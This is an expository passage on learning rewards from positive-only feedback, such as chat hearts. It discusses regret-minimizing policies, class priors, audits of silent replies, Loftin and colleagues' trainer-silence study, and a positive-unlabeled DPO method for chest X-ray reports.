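When the task is to choose a policy, Lazzati and Metelli measure loss as regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best one available, and this changes the advice. Suppose the reply to a message could be a farewell, an answer or a refusal. Always saying farewell has a worst-case regret of 96 points, because users might approve of every answer but only 4% of farewells. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret chooses almost evenly at random, with farewells 34% of the time and answers and refusals about 33% each, which reduces the worst-case regret to 65 points.

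If the company let the same policy consider untried replies, the policy would spread its choices over those too, including the command that deletes files, because the data don't rule out that users would love it. Minimizing regret protects against missing something good, so it needs a separate limit on choosing replies that aren't in the data.

*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, emphasizes that the best compromise can even be a reward that does not fit the data. Suppose the data fit only two accounts: users approve of 80% of farewells and 40% of answers, or of 50% of farewells and 80% of answers. Estimates of 65% for farewells and 60% for answers have the smallest worst-case distance from the truth, but they match neither account.

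### Information from outside the log

If even the choice with the best worst case is poor, the remaining option is to gather new information. Sources differ in which unknown they resolve and how hard they are to obtain.

**The class prior.** Under SCAR, knowing the class prior α fixes the scale and the zero point. Suppose the log contains equal numbers of farewells, answers and refusals, 2% of all replies have hearts, and a survey finds that users approve of 40% of replies. Then c is 0.02/0.40 = 5%, and approval is 80% for farewells, 40% for answers and 0% for refusals. A survey of 400 random replies would estimate the prior to within about five percentage points. But the prior cannot correct for unequal propensities. Without SCAR, the same log and survey would also fit approval rates of 10% for farewells, 50% for answers and 60% for refusals, which rank refusals first.

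**Explicit negatives.** If engineers mark the destructive command as unacceptable, the learner no longer has to give it the same score as a dull restatement of the question, and the engineers can decide how large the penalty should be. When every case is either good or bad, one negative rules out every rule that accepts it, which positives alone can't do, however many there are. When tastes differ, a single dislike shows only that approval is below 100%. Labeling a bad case takes little effort, but someone has to think of it or come across it first.

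Under SCAR, a fair sample of disapproved replies would also identify the class prior, α. In the example of warm and plain replies, half of all replies and 80% of the approved ones were warm. If 40% of the disapproved ones are warm, α must be 0.25, because 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. A precise estimate needs a large sample. With 100 disapproved replies, the 95% interval for α runs from about 0 to 0.4, and with 1,000 it runs from 0.19 to 0.30. Complaints would be a poor substitute, since dissatisfied users differ in how readily they complain.

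**An audit of silent cases.** The company can draw a random sample of replies without hearts and have someone judge them. If a(x) is the share of silent cases that the auditor approves, then

p(x) = q(x) + (1 − q(x))a(x).

This determines approval for each kind of reply in the audit without assuming anything about propensity. Suppose the company audits 100 silent replies of each kind and gets these results.

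| | Farewells | Factual answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement rate | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Approved among 100 silent replies | 48 | 80 | 70 |
| Estimated approval | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| 95% interval | 41–59% | 73–88% | 61–79% |
| Implied propensity | 8% | 2.5% | 0% |

Farewells received the most hearts but rank last in the 300 verdicts. That is too few verdicts to establish that answers are better than refusals, but enough to show that the company should stop rewarding farewells over either.

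The audit also makes the hearts more useful. If the propensity is the same for all factual answers, the company can divide their endorsement rates by 2.5% and compare short answers with long ones without collecting further verdicts. Refusals get no hearts, so the company has to keep auditing them.

Audits have other limits. The auditor has to judge replies on the user's behalf, which is reasonable for factual errors but doubtful for jokes. Rare harms are easy to miss. If advice poisons one person in 10,000, an audit of 300 cases has a 97% chance of containing no poisoning. An audit also covers only the replies in the log, so the company has to repeat it when training changes what the assistant writes.

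The company can ask randomly chosen users whether they approve of a reply. This removes the need for a substitute judge and reaches people who never tap the heart, but some users may not answer. If 70% answer and 80% of those approve, approval among everyone asked is between 56% and 86%. If the company knows only that 4% of replies received hearts, approval could be anywhere from 4% to 100%.

The main drawback of asking users for feedback is that it interrupts them, and a high response rate may take repeated requests. Users can also be wrong when they answer right away. The simulated users who believed that a failed booking had succeeded would have approved if asked at once, so asking some users again a week later may be more useful than asking more users immediately.

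Some methods described as audits collect no verdicts on the unlabeled cases. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) checks a language model that judges which of two replies is better. The method compares the features of unverified comparisons with those of a small set that people have verified, and reverses the judge's choice where the resemblance is weak. The proof assumes that the judge's mistakes are clearly separable from its correct choices, and that the share of comparisons the method matches is no larger than the share that are correct (the class prior). Someone still has to supply a limit on the class prior and a reason to believe the mistakes are separable.

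### Trainers whose silence has a meaning

Silence can be informative without an audit if the learner knows when a person tends to stay silent. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, with people who trained a virtual dog to chase a rat. The rat appeared at one of 12 places around the edge of the screen, the dog ran towards one of the four edges, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing.

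In the first two studies by Loftin and colleagues, trainers used a reward-focused strategy in 125 of 227 sessions: they usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both. In only six sessions they were punishment-focused, usually punishing wrong moves and staying silent after correct ones, and in three they rarely responded at all. The researchers had recruited some of these volunteers from dog-training groups, where rewarding without punishing is common. Paid online workers mostly responded to both correct and wrong moves.

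The model behind their algorithms has three parameters. A trainer misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent after a move that seems correct with probability μ⁺, and stays silent after one that seems wrong with probability μ⁻. For a reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9, the probability of silence is

- after a correct move, 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14%
- after a wrong move, 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 86%.

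Silence therefore makes the odds that the move was wrong about six times as high. For a punishment-focused trainer with the two values of μ swapped, silence raises the odds that the move was correct by the same factor.

Loftin and colleagues tested what happens when a learner assumes the wrong strategy, using simulated trainers in a grid world with 192 possible tasks. The table shows the average number of steps before the learner identified the right task.

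| Learner's assumption | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|
| The correct strategy | 65 | 51 |
| None; it infers the strategy | 69 | 76 |
| Balanced feedback, so silence means nothing | 153 | 191 |
| The opposite strategy | Failed in most runs | Failed in most runs |

With real trainers, the version that inferred the strategy learned the complete task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that ignored silence.

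Explicit feedback reveals the correct move in some situations, so the learner can check whether silence follows correct moves or wrong ones and infer the strategy from that. In the dog task, each situation has only one correct move, so a reward for running left also shows that the other three directions are wrong. The learner can't do this check with a chat log, because a heart on one reply does not mean the other replies are bad.

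Knowing the strategy would also help less with hearts, because they are so rare that a single missing heart is almost no evidence of dislike. Even if the company knew the propensity exactly, it would have to pool many showings of similar replies to learn much.

Strategies can also change during training. One participant rewarded every correct move at first, then only some of them as the dog improved, and ignored mistakes throughout. Silence after a move was therefore strong evidence of an error early in that session but much weaker evidence later. The model of Loftin and colleagues does not account for such changes.

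### Findings missing from X-ray reports

Radiology is a rare case in which an audit, a class prior and a test of SCAR are used together. A radiologist's report mentions some of what an X-ray shows and leaves out other findings, often because they matter less to the doctor who ordered it. In the terms used for hearts given as feedback, a mention is an endorsement, and a finding that is present but unmentioned is a silent positive. A language model trained to write reports from these examples also learns to leave findings out.

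*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) first measured the problem. Two radiologists reviewed chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection, and a finding counted as present if either of them thought it was definitely or probably present.

| Finding | Present but not mentioned | Share of silent reports where it was present |
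|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 16 of 142 (11%) | 20% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 21 of 55 (38%) | 10% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 14 of 32 (44%) | 7% |

Their method, PU-DPO, adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of texts without fitting a separate reward. An editing model produces two versions of each report, a⁺ with a particular finding and a⁻ without it. The model's preference for a⁺ is the probability σ(z), where σ is the logistic function and

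z = β ln[π(a⁺)/π₀(a⁺)] − β ln[π(a⁻)/π₀(a⁻)].

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β is a constant. Ordinary DPO would prefer a⁻ whenever the original report was silent. PU-DPO instead minimizes the PU risk that Xu and Denil used for robots, applied to preferences:

αR_P(a⁺) + R_X(a⁻) − αR_P(a⁻),

where R_P is the average loss on X-rays with a reported finding, R_X is the average loss on all X-rays, and the brackets show which version counts as the right choice.

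A worked example in the paper shows why a few hidden positives matter. In a batch of 64 X-rays, 32 have a reported finding, about six have an unreported one and 26 have none. The model already gives a⁺ a probability of 0.9 when the finding is present. Under ordinary DPO, the reported cases pull the model weakly towards mentioning the finding, since it is nearly right about them. The hidden cases pull it strongly the other way, because their labels make confident, correct answers count as mistakes. By the paper's formulas, the two pulls are 0.10 and 0.18, so training makes the model less likely to mention a finding that is present. With PU-DPO, the net pull is 0.06 towards mentioning it, the same as with perfect labels.

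To test the method under SCAR, Kobayashi and colleagues took X-rays with known findings and deleted mentions of those findings at random. They gave PU-DPO the true α of 0.5. The table shows sensitivity, the share of the findings actually present that the trained model reported.

| Finding and method | No deletions | 20% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion, DPO | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
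| Pleural effusion, PU-DPO | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Cardiomegaly, DPO | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Cardiomegaly, PU-DPO | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

PU-DPO kept its sensitivity as the deletions increased, but it wrongly reported cardiomegaly slightly more often than DPO did. With 30% of mentions deleted, PU-DPO correctly left cardiomegaly out of 87% of the reports where it was absent, compared with 91% for DPO.

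The value of α controls this trade-off. For pleural effusion with 20% deleted, setting α to 0.4 reduced sensitivity to 0.69, no better than DPO, while 0.6 raised it to 0.81 with slightly more false findings. Based on this experiment, the paper recommends erring toward a high α, but it calls a low estimate the safe choice for real reports. The better choice depends on whether a missed finding or a false one does more harm, which cannot be learned from the data.

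Radiology reports do not always omit findings at random. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on 500 X-rays for which five radiologists had established the findings by majority vote. They compared the images of reported and unreported positives, which should look alike under SCAR. The test found no difference for atelectasis (p = 0.98) or pleural effusion (p = 0.94), though with only 20 unreported effusions it could easily have missed one. For cardiomegaly, it rejected SCAR (p = 0.016). Reports had left out 102 of the 151 enlarged hearts, and the ones they mentioned were not a random sample. Earlier research suggests this is partly because doctors in intensive care often order an X-ray to check the position of a tube or other device, and the report may then omit the heart.

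PU-DPO recovered more unreported cases of atelectasis than ordinary DPO did, but no more cases of cardiomegaly, although it had worked well on cardiomegaly when the deletions were random. The comparison is uncertain with so few X-rays, but the result is what the theory predicts, because PU-DPO uses the reported cases to represent the unreported ones, and here the two groups differed.

This failure did not appear in a larger test on more than 40,000 X-rays from each of two hospitals' collections. There, PU-DPO matched or beat DPO on every finding, including cardiomegaly, with all three language models. But the test counted only findings that the original reports had explicitly confirmed or ruled out, so it included none of the silent cases. Kobayashi and colleagues propose letting the omission rate depend on context, such as whether the patient was in intensive care, and having radiologists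 re-read more X-rays to check the result.
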